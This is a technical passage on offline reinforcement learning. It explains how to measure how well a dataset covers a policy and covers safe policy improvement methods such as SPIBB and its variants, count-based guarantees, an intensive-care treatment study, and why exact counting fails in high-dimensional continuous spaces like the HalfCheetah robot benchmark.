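The simplest measure of a dataset's breadth is the share of all state-action pairs it contains, but this can be a poor guide to coverage. If there are ten actions, expert data with one action in each state contain only 10 per cent of the pairs, yet C* can be 1. A dataset with one record of every pair has a share of 100 per cent but gives almost no information about any of them.

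Another measure is the unseen mass, the probability that the next record from the same process would show a pair absent from the dataset. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's, is

unseen mass ≈ (number of pairs seen exactly once)/N

A record's pair is absent from the other N − 1 records exactly when that pair's count is 1. The estimate is therefore the share of records whose pairs would have been new to the rest of the dataset, and its expected value equals the expected unseen mass after N − 1 independent records. If 300 pairs appear exactly once among 10,000 records, about 3 per cent of future records would show new pairs. The typical error is at most about 1/√N, or one percentage point here.

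The estimate applies only to the process that produced the data. Suppose the specialist hospital never used the new drug, and each of the other two pairs appears hundreds of times in its 1,000 records. No pair has a count of 1, so the estimated unseen mass is zero. But a policy that gives the new drug to everyone with the rare illness would produce an unseen pair in 10 per cent of its decisions.

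If each patient has one decision, the behaviour probabilities are known and the mix of patients stays the same, a user can partly correct for a new policy by weighting each pair seen once by π(a | s) divided by the behaviour policy's probability of that action. Weighting cannot account for actions that the behaviour policy never takes. Over several decisions, the weights multiply. Jiang and Xie give an example with a single state and two actions, which the behaviour policy chooses with equal probability. For a policy that always takes the same action, the largest ratio of its occupancy to the behaviour policy's is only 2, but the weight for a trajectory of 20 decisions can reach 2²⁰, or about a million.

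Dependence between records causes a further error. If each patient stays in the same unusual state for several weeks, few state-action pairs have a count of 1, even though the next patient may well have new ones. It is safer to remove whole patients instead of single records, and to measure the share of each patient's records whose pairs appear in no other patient.

A user can also simulate a learned policy in the empirical model and measure how much time it spends at pairs with few records. This tests the policy that the program would use, but the model's errors affect the simulated occupancy, which becomes meaningless after the first unseen pair. Even if the policy spends little time at such pairs, the data may not cover the optimal policy, because a pessimistic program avoids poorly recorded pairs whether or not they are valuable.

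### Coverage when functions replace tables

When a fitted function shares information between pairs, a policy may be well covered even if it visits pairs that never appear in the data. The ratio d^π/d^b is infinite at those pairs, but the function's error there may still be limited. Jiang and Xie describe coefficients that compare errors instead of densities.

Let f be a candidate Q-function from a class F. Its Bellman error at a state-action pair (s, a) is the difference between f(s, a) and the expected sum of the reward and the discounted value that f assigns to the next state under π. One coefficient, C^sq, is the largest ratio, over all f in F, of the mean squared Bellman error under π's occupancy to the mean squared Bellman error under the data. A smaller coefficient, C^avg, uses the square of the mean error under π's occupancy as the numerator, so errors of opposite sign can cancel.

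Suppose the effect of a drug is a straight line in its dose, with one decision per patient. Half the records show 10 mg and half show 30 mg. Formulas that Jiang and Xie give for linear functions lead to these upper bounds:

| Policy | Density ratio | C^sq | C^avg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 20 mg | infinite | 1 | 1 |
| Always 40 mg | infinite | 5 | 5 |
| Half 0 mg, half 40 mg | infinite | 4 | 1 |

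Evaluating the 40 mg policy takes about five times as much data as the 20 mg policy, because an error in the slope has a larger effect outside the recorded range. In the last row, a slope error shifts the estimates for the two doses in opposite directions, so it cancels in the policy's average value but not in the separate estimates. All these figures assume the true effect is a straight line. If it isn't, the data provide no check on the prediction at 40 mg.

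When a task involves more than one decision, it isn't enough for F to contain the true Q-function. Jiang and Xie cite a result that repeated fitting can diverge even with infinite data and a one-parameter linear class that contains the true Q-function. The usual remedy is to assume Bellman completeness, which means that for every f in F, the one-step target computed from f is also in F. A larger class can violate this assumption more severely than a smaller one, so a more flexible class is not always safer.

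Under completeness and all-policy coverage, the loss from choosing the policy with the highest estimated value is at most of order

V_max/(1 − γ) · √(C·log(|F||Π|/δ)/N)

where V_max is the largest possible value, |F| and |Π| are the numbers of candidate functions and policies, and C is the largest concentrability coefficient of any candidate policy. The number of states no longer appears directly, but C can still be enormous. If 20 successive choices between two actions always lead to different states, there are 2²⁰ possible paths, and no data distribution can bring C below about a million.

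Pessimism replaces this maximum with the coefficient of a single comparison policy, as in the tabular case. The method Jiang and Xie describe keeps every function in F whose estimated Bellman error is small enough and scores each policy by the lowest value that any remaining function gives it. The method doesn't require the coefficient as an input, and the comparison policy can be any well-covered candidate if the data don't cover the optimal one. The guarantee requires F to contain the Q-function of every candidate policy, but it requires completeness only for the comparison policy.

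Computing that lowest value is efficient for linear functions but difficult for neural networks. Jiang and Xie note that practical versions use simpler updates that break the guarantee. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) recommends estimating density ratios or similar measures of coverage before adopting a policy, and collecting more data if coverage is poor. But these estimates become unreliable where there are few records.

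## Trusting a pair only above a minimum count

A graded penalty falls gradually as a pair's count rises. The alternative is to set a minimum count, N∧, and use the estimates only for pairs that reach it. For the other pairs, the program usually follows the behaviour policy, so a hospital would keep its current practice wherever it has too few records to judge a change.

Researchers call the goal of such methods safe policy improvement. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy's value must be no more than a small margin ζ below the behaviour policy's, but the learned policy doesn't have to be nearly optimal.

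### Copying the behaviour policy where records are few

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, introduced a widely used algorithm of this kind, SPIBB. It takes the behaviour policy as an input and runs as follows:

1. Count the records of each pair, compute the empirical model P̂, and mark every pair with n(s, a) below N∧ as uncertain.
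2. Start with the behaviour policy as the current policy.
3. Compute the current policy's Q-function in the empirical model.
4. In each state, give every uncertain action the same probability as the behaviour policy does. Give all the remaining probability to the action with the highest Q among the others.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the policy stops changing.

Suppose physicians give treatment A to 60 per cent of patients in some state, B to 35 per cent and C to 5 per cent, and the dataset contains 120, 70 and 10 records of these treatments in that state. With N∧ = 20, only C counts as uncertain. The new policy still gives C to 5 per cent of patients, whatever its ten results look like, and gives the other 95 per cent whichever of A and B has the higher estimate.

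In the earlier two-action problem, the dataset has 100 records of the good action and one of the bad. If the behaviour policy takes the bad action 1 per cent of the time, SPIBB must do the same, even if that action looks bad in the data. Its expected loss is then 0.01, compared with 0.16 for the greedy rule and about 0.00006 for the lower-confidence-bound rule.

Laroche and colleagues also tested a variant that may lower the probability of an uncertain action but not raise it. In the two-action problem, the variant drops the bad action unless its single reward exceeds the good action's average, which reduces the expected loss to about 0.0016. The variant has no proven guarantee, but it did better than the original in most of their experiments. They suggest it benefits from the behaviour policy's tendency to choose better-than-average actions.

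Above the cutoff, SPIBB uses the estimates without correction, so choosing the highest one still favours overestimates. If ten treatments each cure half of all patients and each has 20 records, the highest observed cure rate averages about 0.67. A higher cutoff reduces this overestimation but leaves fewer pairs where the program can improve on the behaviour policy.

### The count that the guarantee requires

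Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy's true improvement over the behaviour policy is at least its estimated improvement minus

4V_max/(1 − γ) · √((2/N∧) · log(2SA·2^S/δ))

where V_max is the largest possible absolute value of the return. The square root is Weissman's bound on the error in a pair's transition probabilities. Multiplying it by 2V_max/(1 − γ) bounds the resulting error in a policy's value, and this error counts twice because the program estimates both the new policy and the behaviour policy in the same model. The estimated improvement is never negative, since the program could always have kept the behaviour policy.

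The bound contains only the counts of pairs above the cutoff. The proof leaves out the other counts by treating a well-recorded action and any uncertain actions that follow it as one long step, which consists of taking the first action and then doing as the physicians did. If the physicians' decisions produced the dataset, it contains direct samples of these steps, with the uncertain actions appearing about as often as the physicians chose them.

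The estimated improvement is unknown until the program has run. Setting it to zero and solving for the cutoff gives

N∧ = 32V_max²/(ζ²(1 − γ)²) · log(2SA·2^S/δ)

If we choose ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.1 for a small problem with 25 states, four actions, γ = 0.95 and V_max = 1, the logarithm is about 25 and the factor in front of it is 1.28 million. The formula therefore requires about 32 million records of every pair at which the policy may depart from the behaviour policy. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) call the required counts "prohibitively large".

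Without copying, every pair in the problem would have to meet a minimum count. Laroche and colleagues give a formula for that case with 8 in place of 32, which comes to about 8 million records per pair. SPIBB therefore requires four times as many records per pair, but only for pairs where the policy changes.

In practice, researchers choose N∧ by trial. Laroche and colleagues mostly used values between 5 and 20. At N∧ = 20, the error term for the 25-state problem is about 126, although no return can exceed 1. The theorem remains true at this setting, but any policy would satisfy its bound, so the evidence that a policy is safe has to come from experiments.

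### Experiments with small cutoffs

Laroche and colleagues ran their main test on a five-by-five grid. A move goes in the intended direction 75 per cent of the time, to each side 10 per cent, and backwards 5 per cent. The only reward is 1 for reaching the far corner. With γ = 0.95, the behaviour policy has a value of 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. They generated 100,000 datasets, trained each algorithm on them, and reported the average result over all runs and over the worst 1 per cent.

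Planning with P̂ alone beat the behaviour policy on average, but its worst runs did far worse than that policy, sometimes even with very large datasets. As in the two-action problem, the planner overrated actions whose only one or two records had lucky outcomes. Both versions of SPIBB matched or beat the behaviour policy in the worst 1 per cent of runs, except that the original version did slightly worse with a low cutoff and only ten trajectories.

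The comparison with a graded penalty is more mixed. Laroche and colleagues tested RaMDP, which reduces the reward of rarely recorded pairs by an amount that depends on a constant κ. At κ = 0.003, it matched the better SPIBB variant on average, though some runs on small datasets were catastrophic. At 0.002 or below, it behaved like planning without a penalty, and at 0.004 or above, it stayed where the data were plentiful instead of heading for the goal. SPIBB was much less sensitive to its cutoff. When the cutoff is too high, SPIBB falls back on the behaviour policy, which at least reaches the goal.

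Copying the behaviour policy works less well when that policy is poor. Laroche and colleagues tested this on randomly generated problems with 50 states and four actions, using behaviour policies that ranged from nearly random to nearly optimal. When the policy was nearly random, plain planning and RaMDP did best, even in their worst runs, and SPIBB was too cautious on small datasets. Only the SPIBB algorithms avoided serious losses in the worst 1 per cent of runs when the policy was nearly optimal.

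"Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping" (SPIBB) also tests its rule on a simulated helicopter steered by a neural network, using approximate counts based on the distance between states. With datasets of 10,000 to 30,000 transitions, standard deep Q-learning produced policies worse than the behaviour policy. Adding the SPIBB rule produced policies that beat the behaviour policy on average at cutoffs of 1 or more, and in the worst 10 per cent of runs at cutoffs of 8 or more.

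### What copying assumes

SPIBB needs the behaviour policy's probabilities, which a hospital can't look up. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) proves safety bounds for a version that estimates them from the records. But the estimates are least accurate in the states where SPIBB relies on them most. If only four recorded patients were in a state and one received treatment C, the estimated probability of C is 25 per cent. If physicians actually choose C for 5 per cent of such patients, the new policy gives it five times as often as they do. Sharma, Benac and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*, found that replacing the true probabilities with estimated ones clearly worsened SPIBB's worst runs on a grid problem.

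Copying also preserves any harm that the behaviour policy does. Galesloot and colleagues point out that SPIBB compares a policy only with current practice and gives no bound on how often that policy leads to disaster. They therefore remove dangerous actions first. They use Hoeffding's inequality to put an interval around every transition probability, then compute the lowest chance those intervals allow of reaching a target state without passing through an unsafe one. The program may use an action only if this chance is high enough.

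A rarely recorded pair has such wide intervals that it passes only if even its worst possible next state is safe enough. The user therefore has to specify which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible. On four benchmarks, the restriction usually improved SPIBB's average and worst-case results, particularly when data were scarce.

### Reducing the required count

The term 2^S in SPIBB's formula makes the required count grow in proportion to the number of states. In *More for Less*, Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023) remove this term by splitting each transition into a series of two-way branches. Suppose that of 100 patients who received a treatment, 50 recovered, 30 stayed the same, 15 got worse and 5 died. The first branch separates the 50 who recovered from the 50 who did not. The second separates the 30 who stayed the same from the remaining 20, and the third separates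 the 15 who got worse from the 5 who died. Multiplying the estimated probabilities along the branches gives back the original estimates. For example, the estimated chance of getting worse is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.15.

Limiting each branch to two outcomes replaces 2^S with 2² but adds intermediate states. The later branches have fewer records, but the program has no choice to make there, so the proof treats them like copied actions. The logarithm in the formula becomes log(8S²A²/δ), which grows only logarithmically with the number of states. The splitting happens only in the proof, so SPIBB runs unchanged.

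Wienhöft and colleagues tighten the result further by replacing Weissman's bound with an exact interval from the beta distribution, which describes an unknown probability after a given number of successes and failures. This step assumes that all values of the probability were equally likely beforehand. With four actions and the same γ, V_max, ζ and δ as before, the formulas require approximately the following counts:

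| States | SPIBB | Two-way branches | Two-way branches, beta interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 32 million | 17 million | 12 million |
| 100 | 100 million | 21 million | 16 million |
| 1,000 | 900 million | 27 million | 22 million |

Wienhöft and colleagues acknowledge that more than 10 million records per pair is still infeasible, so they tested their bounds indirectly. They ran SPIBB with a hand-picked cutoff, computed the loss ζ that its theorem allows, and found the lower cutoffs at which their own bounds allow the same loss. With 25 states and two-way branches, a cutoff of 20 becomes about 11. They repeated the experiment 1,000 times for each dataset size on two problems with 25 states and one with 376. On the five-by-five grid, the version with beta intervals began to improve on the behaviour policy with about half as much data as SPIBB needed. This confirms that a lower cutoff lets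 a program learn sooner, but it is little evidence for the guarantee, because the matched loss of about 126 is far larger than any real loss could be.

Knowing which pairs behave alike can raise the counts, because their records can be pooled. In *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025) assume that the user knows which pairs share the same transition probabilities, even if the values are unknown. For example, every move on a slippery grid may have the same probability of slipping. They add up the records of all pairs that share probabilities and compare the total with N∧. With N∧ set to 200, this reduced the data needed by a factor of more than 100 on a grid problem and in a game of rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent.

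Pooling also spreads mistakes, because an error in the shared estimate affects many pairs at once. The worst runs fell further below the behaviour policy than SPIBB's did. Raising the cutoff from 200 to 1,000 in the rock-paper-scissors game suppressed the effect. Engelen and colleagues note that every observed loss was within the loss the theory allows, but that is a weak test. The allowed loss was about 2,895 in a simulated taxi task. In the game, which has 20 rounds, no policy can score more than 40 points below another if a win scores 1 and a defeat −1, and the allowed loss was about 41 at the lower cutoff and 19 at the higher one.

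### Spending an error budget

A cutoff of 20 treats 19 records and 20 records as completely different, although Hoeffding's half-width barely changes between them, from 0.312 to 0.304. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replace the cutoff with a budget. Their method, Soft-SPIBB, allows any policy π that satisfies, in every state,

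Σ_a e(s, a) · |π(a | s) − π_b(a | s)| ≤ ε

Here π_b is the behaviour policy, e(s, a) is an error bound proportional to 1/√n(s, a), and ε is the budget. The new policy can shift a lot of probability between actions with many samples, but only a little elsewhere.

One of the error bounds e that Nadjahi and colleagues use is √(2 log(2SA/δ)/n), which is about 3.9/√n for 25 states, four actions and δ = 0.1. With ε = 0.5, the program can shift up to 64 percentage points of probability from one action with 100 records to another with 100 records. If the second action has four records, the program can shift up to 21 points. SPIBB with a cutoff of 20 would not change that action's probability. SPIBB is a special case of the budget rule, in which e is infinite below the cutoff and ε/2 above it.

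The exact method solves a small optimisation problem in each state. A faster approximation repeatedly moves probability from the action with the lowest Q to the action that offers the largest gain per unit of error, until the error budget runs out. On random problems with a nearly optimal behaviour policy, the approximation beat SPIBB both on average and in the worst 1 per cent of runs. It also beat SPIBB on both measures in the helicopter task, where it was less sensitive to its setting.

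Soft-SPIBB has a guaranteed loss of at most εV_max/(1 − γ) if the program improves the behaviour policy only once instead of repeatedly. At γ = 0.95 and V_max = 1, guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 requires ε = 0.005. Switching completely from one action to another would then take about 2.4 million records of each action. In the experiments, a single round of improvement was no safer than repeated rounds, and with large datasets it did not reach the best policy.

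The proof needs an extra assumption for repeated improvement. When the program takes any action and then follows the behaviour policy, the error bound at the next pair must on average be less than 1/γ times the bound at the current pair. At γ = 0.95, counts can fall by only about 10 per cent from one step to the next. But if 100 patients who received a treatment spread evenly over four states that no other patients reach, the count falls to 25 or less and the error bound at least doubles. Wienhöft and colleagues note that the assumption rarely holds.

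*Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (2022) tested the approximate algorithm and two modified versions on random problems and on a simulated river task. All three used δ = 1, which makes a guarantee with probability 1 − δ meaningless, so here too δ and ε work as tuning constants.

### An action that leads to rarely seen states

Sharma and colleagues describe a problem in which the counts at later states are misleading. From the starting state, one action leads into a "forest" of many rarely visited states with good outcomes, and another leads into a similar forest with bad outcomes. The behaviour policy usually takes a third action, which leads along a middle road with mediocre results.

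Suppose 100 patients received a certain drug and each then went through a different series of states. Their returns, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.8, while patients on the usual treatment averaged 0.5. If the patients are independent, Hoeffding's half-width for the drug is 0.136, so the data are enough to show that it is better. But every state after the drug has only one record. A count-based penalty can reduce the value of each of these states to zero, and value iteration then carries the zeros back to the drug, so the program rejects it even though the data support it.

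A cutoff can fail in the same way, depending on how the algorithm treats pairs below it. Sharma and colleagues tested PQI, an algorithm that excludes pairs whose share of the data is below a set level. Even with fairly large datasets, PQI did poorly in the worst 5 per cent of runs on the forest problem. They point out that lowering the level might help it find the good forest but could also lead it to choose the bad one.

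Their own algorithm, Decision Points RL, judges an action by the returns that followed it in the records. It selects the actions that meet two conditions:

- the pair has at least N∧ records;
- its average recorded return is at least as high as the average for all patients in that state.

A state with at least one such action is a decision point. In every other state the program outputs "defer", and the physician decides as usual. Learning a policy therefore doesn't require the behaviour policy's probabilities, although estimating the combined policy's performance still does.

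To plan over several decisions, the program builds a reduced model that contains only the decision points. Each transition runs from one decision point to the next in the same trajectory, however many steps lie between them, and its reward is the discounted total collected on the way. In the forest problem, these long transitions skip over all the rarely seen states. The low counts of those states therefore no longer matter, but this also means the program can't improve any decision inside the forest.

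The guarantee follows from an identity called the performance difference lemma. The gap in value between a new policy and the behaviour policy is 1/(1 − γ) times the average advantage of the actions that the new policy takes, where an action's advantage is its Q minus the state's value, both under the behaviour policy. Deferring has an advantage of zero. Elsewhere, the program chooses only actions whose estimated advantage isn't negative, so it can lose only through estimation error. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most

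V_max/(1 − γ) · √(log(C/δ)/N∧)

where C is the number of pairs with at least N∧ records. The proof treats this set of pairs as fixed, although it depends on the data. Replacing C with SA, the number of all pairs, would avoid the problem and increase the bound only slightly, because C appears inside a logarithm.

For the 25-state problem with C = 100, a loss of at most 0.1 requires about 276,000 records per pair, compared with SPIBB's 32 million. Most of the reduction comes from bounding an average return directly instead of a whole distribution over next states. A factor of four comes from assuming that rewards are never negative, which halves the range of returns.

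### Counting neighbours in intensive-care records

When states are continuous, exact repeats are rare, so Sharma and colleagues count neighbours. n(s, a) becomes the number of recorded states within distance r of s in which physicians took action a. The program averages the returns of these neighbours and applies the same two conditions. A larger r finds more neighbours but includes less similar patients. The guarantee therefore gains a term 3ε_r, where ε_r is the largest difference in Q between a state and its neighbours. This version also plans only one decision ahead, because it estimates returns as if physicians made all the later decisions.

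Sharma and colleagues applied it to patients with dangerously low blood pressure at a Boston hospital. Each patient had at least seven readings below 65 mmHg in the first 72 hours of intensive care. The 16 actions combine four levels of intravenous fluid with four levels of drugs that raise blood pressure. The distance between patients is a weighted sum over measurements and treatment history. The weights, such as 15 for lactate and 3 for creatinine, come from earlier work on the same task. The training set contains 500 patients and 28,944 transitions.

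The researchers tried cutoffs of 10, 30 and 50 and reported results for N∧ = 50 and r = 10. With these settings, the program deferred to the physicians more than 95 per cent of the time. It was the only method tested whose estimated value was higher than that of the physicians' own decisions. The other methods included SPIBB, PQI and conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimates of actions unlike those in the data. Sharma and colleagues argue that making so few changes would also be practical, because a physician could review each one.

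The improvement was estimated from records of other patients rather than measured in a trial. The estimate depends on a fitted model of the physicians' behaviour and a fitted Q-function, and Sharma and colleagues expect both to be imperfect in parts of the state space. The formal guarantee doesn't help at this scale either, because it required 276,000 records per pair in the small grid example, almost ten times as many as the whole training set contains here.

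A count of 50 can also overstate the evidence. The proof uses at most one neighbouring state from each patient, but in practice the program counts all of a patient's neighbouring states to reduce variance. The training set has about 58 transitions per patient, and a patient's condition often changes little between measurements, so 50 neighbours could come from a few patients, or in an extreme case from one. Requiring neighbours from a minimum number of patients would be closer to what the proof assumes, but would make the program defer even more often.

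## Why exact counts fail in large and continuous spaces

Intensive-care measurements almost never repeat exactly, so Sharma and colleagues counted neighbouring states instead of identical ones. Exact repeats are similarly rare whenever states or actions consist of many measured numbers.

### Counting the movements of a simulated robot

HalfCheetah is a simulated two-legged robot that runs in a vertical plane, and researchers often use it to test offline learning. Gymnasium's *Half Cheetah* page lists 17 numbers in each state: one height, seven angles and nine velocities. An action is six torques between −1 and 1, one for each thigh, shin and foot. A state-action pair is therefore a point in a 23-dimensional space.

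The halfcheetah-medium dataset from *D4RL* (2020), a widely used collection of offline datasets, contains a million transitions. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes them as 1,000 trajectories of 1,000 steps each. At 0.05 seconds per step, this is about 14 hours of running.

The simulator computes every number to many decimal places, so almost every recorded state-action pair has a count of 1, and every other pair has a count of 0. Shen and Huang (2024), in *Grid-Mapping Pseudo-Count Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that direct counting is impossible in a continuous space because it has infinitely many possible pairs. One workaround is to divide each dimension into bins and count the records in each grid cell.

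With ten bins in each of the 23 dimensions, the grid has 10²³ cells, and a million transitions can occupy at most one in 10¹⁷ of them. If the transitions were scattered at random, almost certainly no two would share a cell. Two bins per dimension still give 2²³ cells, or about 8.4 million. At least 88 per cent of these are empty, and with random scattering about 89 per cent of the transitions would be alone in their cells. Yet these bins are already so coarse that torques of 0.01 and 1 fall into the same one. To average 100 transitions per cell, the grid could have only about 1.5 bins per dimension.

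Real records cluster in some cells because a robot with a regular gait keeps returning to similar positions. But successive records are only 0.05 seconds apart, so several in one cell may come from the same part of a single stride, and the higher count then adds little evidence.

When nearly every count is 0 or 1, counts do little more than separate recorded state–action pairs from unrecorded ones. A penalty of β/√n is the same for every recorded pair, so it doesn't change which of them looks best. Every unrecorded pair gets the same maximum penalty, whether its torques differ slightly from recorded ones or push in the opposite direction. SPIBB with a cutoff of 20 would copy the behaviour policy in every state. The Good–Turing estimate of the unseen probability mass would be 100 per cent, since every recorded pair appears exactly once.

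The number of occupied cells can still help compare whole datasets. *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) divides D4RL data from HalfCheetah and two other robots into grid cells and counts the distinct cells in each dataset. Soft actor-critic, which makes no allowance for missing data, beat a random policy only on datasets that occupied many cells. The count measures a dataset's breadth but doesn't show which estimates made from the data are reliable.

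### Wider cells and the best possible rate

Wider cells contain more records, but they also pool pairs that differ more. Suppose each of the D dimensions is scaled to run from 0 to 1, outcomes also lie between 0 and 1, and the program must estimate the mean outcome of every pair after a single decision. Assume the mean is smooth, in that it changes between any two pairs by at most L times their largest difference in any one coordinate. The program divides the space into cells of width h and uses the average outcome in each cell as the estimate for every pair in that cell.

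Pairs in the same cell differ by at most h in each coordinate, so pooling them causes an error of at most Lh. If the N records are spread evenly, a cell of volume h^D holds about N·h^D of them, so the sampling error is about 1/√(N·h^D), leaving out a constant. Together,

error ≈ Lh + 1/√(N·h^D)

The first term grows with h and the second shrinks. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best width:

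h = (D/(2L√N))^(2/(D+2))

Both this width and the resulting error are proportional to N^(−1/(D+2)), so halving the error takes 2^(D+2) times as much data. The cells have to be half as wide, so there are 2^D times as many, and each needs four times as many records by the square-root rule.

For a million records and L = 1, the formulas give:

| Dimensions | Best cell width | Records per cell | Error | Data needed to halve the error |
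|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.006 | 6,300 | 0.02 | 8 times |
| 2 | 0.03 | 1,000 | 0.06 | 16 times |
| 6 | 0.23 | 160 | 0.31 | 256 times |
| 23 | 0.70 | 270 | 0.76 | 34 million times |

Guessing 0.5 for every pair would never be wrong by more than 0.5, so in 23 dimensions the million records give a weaker guarantee than a guess made without data. Halving the error would take about 34 trillion transitions, or 53,000 years of running.

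Better algorithms cannot avoid this rate in general. Shah and Xie (2018), in *Q-learning with Nearest Neighbors*, studied problems with a d-dimensional continuous state space and finitely many actions. They proved that for any learning algorithm, there is such a problem where estimating Q* to within ε at every state-action pair requires on the order of 1/ε^(d+2) samples, up to a logarithmic factor. This lower bound holds however the samples are collected, so it applies offline too.

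Shah and Xie's method covers the state space with balls of radius h and counts the visits to each combination of ball and action. Treating all the states in a ball as one introduces errors that add up over many steps, so the balls have to be very small. The required radius is ε(1 − γ)/(4C), where ε is the target error and C is the smoothness constant of Q*. If γ = 0.99, Q* can change by its full range across the state space, and ε is a tenth of that range, then the radius is 1/4,000 of the width of the space. The method needs on the order of 1/ε^(d+3) samples, where d is the dimension of the state space. *Minimax Optimal Q Learning with Nearest Neighbors* (2023) presents a later version that reaches the optimal exponent.

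Chen and Qi (2022), in *On Well-posedness and Minimax Optimal Rates of Nonparametric Q-function Estimation*, proved lower bounds on the error in estimating Q from offline data with continuous states and actions. The bounds are for the simpler task of evaluating one fixed policy, and they hold even when the data cover the whole space. Up to logarithmic factors, the best possible rate is N^(−p/(2p+D)), where D is the combined number of state and action dimensions, as in the cell argument, and p is roughly the number of derivatives of Q that stay bounded. At p = 1, this matches the rate for cells. The exponent is the same for the average error as for the largest, so the difficulty isn't limited to a few unusual state-action pairs.

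Under this rate, halving the error takes 4 × 2^(D/p) times as much data, so greater smoothness (larger p) helps a great deal. In 23 dimensions, the factor is about 34 million at p = 1, 11,600 at p = 2 and 15 at p = 12. Averages over cells cannot benefit from greater smoothness because they are constant within each cell, so Chen and Qi fit smooth curves such as splines instead. A running robot's Q-function is probably not smooth enough for this, though, because the robot's velocities change almost instantly when a foot hits the ground.

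These lower bounds describe the hardest problems in a class. They also concern estimates of Q, while a good policy requires only that the best action in each state it visits have the highest estimated value. HalfCheetah may therefore be much easier than the bounds imply.

### What a count assumes

A count of n implies an uncertainty of about 1/√n only under certain assumptions:

1. The records in a cell are interchangeable, meaning that their outcomes are draws from one distribution.
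2. The estimate for a pair uses only that pair's records.
3. The model class contains the truth.
4. The conditions in which the program will use its policy match those that produced the data.

In a small table, the estimate P̂ for a state-action pair uses only that pair's own records, and the table can represent any transition probabilities. Those records are interchangeable if the state description is complete. In a grid, records in the same cell are only approximately interchangeable, and the pooling error Lh measures how much this can distort the estimate.

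Neural networks, the usual choice for continuous problems, are even less like a table. Every record adjusts parameters that all the estimates share, so the estimate for a state-action pair also depends on the records of other pairs. This can make the estimate better or worse than the pair's count suggests.

A straight-line model can be wrong at a dose with many records and right at a dose with none. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 patients at each of three doses, 10, 20 and 30 mg, and the true cure rates are 0.3, 0.9 and 0.3. The best-fitting line is flat at 0.5. At 20 mg it is wrong by 0.4, although Hoeffding's 95% half-width for 10,000 records is only 0.0136. If the true cure rate changes continuously with the dose, it must equal 0.5 somewhere between 10 and 20 mg, so the line is exactly right at a dose that no patient received.

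The large error at 20 mg comes from misspecification, not from sharing alone. If the linear model were correctly specified and fitted by least squares, and every outcome had the same variance σ², the Gauss–Markov theorem implies that the variance of the estimate at a pair with n records would be at most σ²/n, and it could be far lower. Sharing only helps in this case, so a penalty based on the count would be safe but too cautious.

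Neural networks are flexible enough to avoid the straight line's error, but when they learn Q, errors at unrecorded pairs can still spread to well-recorded ones through the training targets. Levine and colleagues warn that expressive models generally make this problem worse because they leave the program vulnerable to differences between recorded and new behaviour.

### Gaps, hidden variables and irrelevant inputs

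A state-action pair with a count of zero may lie between two well-recorded pairs. Suppose the nearest recorded pair is 0.05 away and has 10,000 records, and the Lipschitz constant L is 1. Using that pair's average as the estimate for the unrecorded pair gives an error of at most 0.05 + 0.0136, or about 0.064, with 95 per cent confidence. This bound is tighter than Hoeffding's half-width for a pair with 100 records, which is 0.136, but a count-based penalty would treat the unrecorded pair as completely unknown.

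Li, Zhan and colleagues (2022) found in *When Data Geometry Meets Deep Function* that neural networks often estimate values accurately in gaps in the data. They trained Q-networks on random walks along a line, using datasets that covered different parts of the space. Errors tended to be low inside or near the convex hull of the data, the smallest convex shape that contains all the records, but were large farther outside it.

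In a second test, Li, Zhan and colleagues removed the data from two small areas of a simulated maze, both on the route to the goal. Three leading offline methods then failed, although the missing areas lay close to recorded paths. The team's own method limits how far the policy can move from the recorded actions instead of requiring the policy to stay where data are dense.

They also proved that, for very wide networks, the difference between the output at an unseen pair and the output at the nearest recorded pair has a limit, which shrinks as the two pairs get closer. This limits how fast the output can change, but not how wrong it can be. If the true value drops sharply between the two pairs, as at the edge of a cliff, the network's smooth estimate can be badly wrong, and the dataset would contain no record that shows the error.

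A high count can be just as misleading when the records omit something important. Suppose half of all patients are robust and half are frail, but the records don't show which. With or without a certain drug, 80 per cent of robust patients recover and 20 per cent of frail ones do. Physicians give the drug to 90 per cent of robust patients and 10 per cent of frail ones, so 74 per cent of treated patients recover, compared with 26 per cent of untreated patients. If everyone received the drug, only 50 per cent would recover.

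With 10,000 treated patients, the interval's half-width is 0.0136 but the error is 0.24, so more records would only narrow the interval around the wrong value. The average is accurate for the patients physicians chose to treat, but not for a policy that treats everyone, because that policy changes the mix of patients. For problems of this kind, Levine and colleagues define a partially observed Markov decision process, in which the program receives only an observation that depends on the true state.

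Irrelevant inputs cause the opposite problem by making familiar states look new. On flat ground, HalfCheetah's horizontal position doesn't affect how the robot should move, but a robot that keeps running forward never returns to the same position. If the state included horizontal position, the same stride would fall into new cells each time. Gymnasium leaves it out of the state by default.

Random inputs have a similar effect. Suppose a state-action pair has 1,024 records and someone adds the results of ten coin flips to the state description. The records are now split among 1,024 versions of the pair, averaging one each, although the evidence about the action hasn't changed. Counting neighbours doesn't solve this unless the distance measure gives the coin flips little weight. A user can't simply drop every input that splits the records, either. Recording whether patients are frail would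 also split them, but would correct the error about the drug.

### Fewer dimensions than coordinates

The arithmetic for HalfCheetah assumes that the data could lie anywhere in the 23-dimensional space. But a running robot's joints move together, so the records may lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions. A surface of d dimensions crosses on the order of 10^d cells of a grid with ten bins per dimension, so a million records would average roughly 100 per occupied cell if d is 4 and about one if d is 6.

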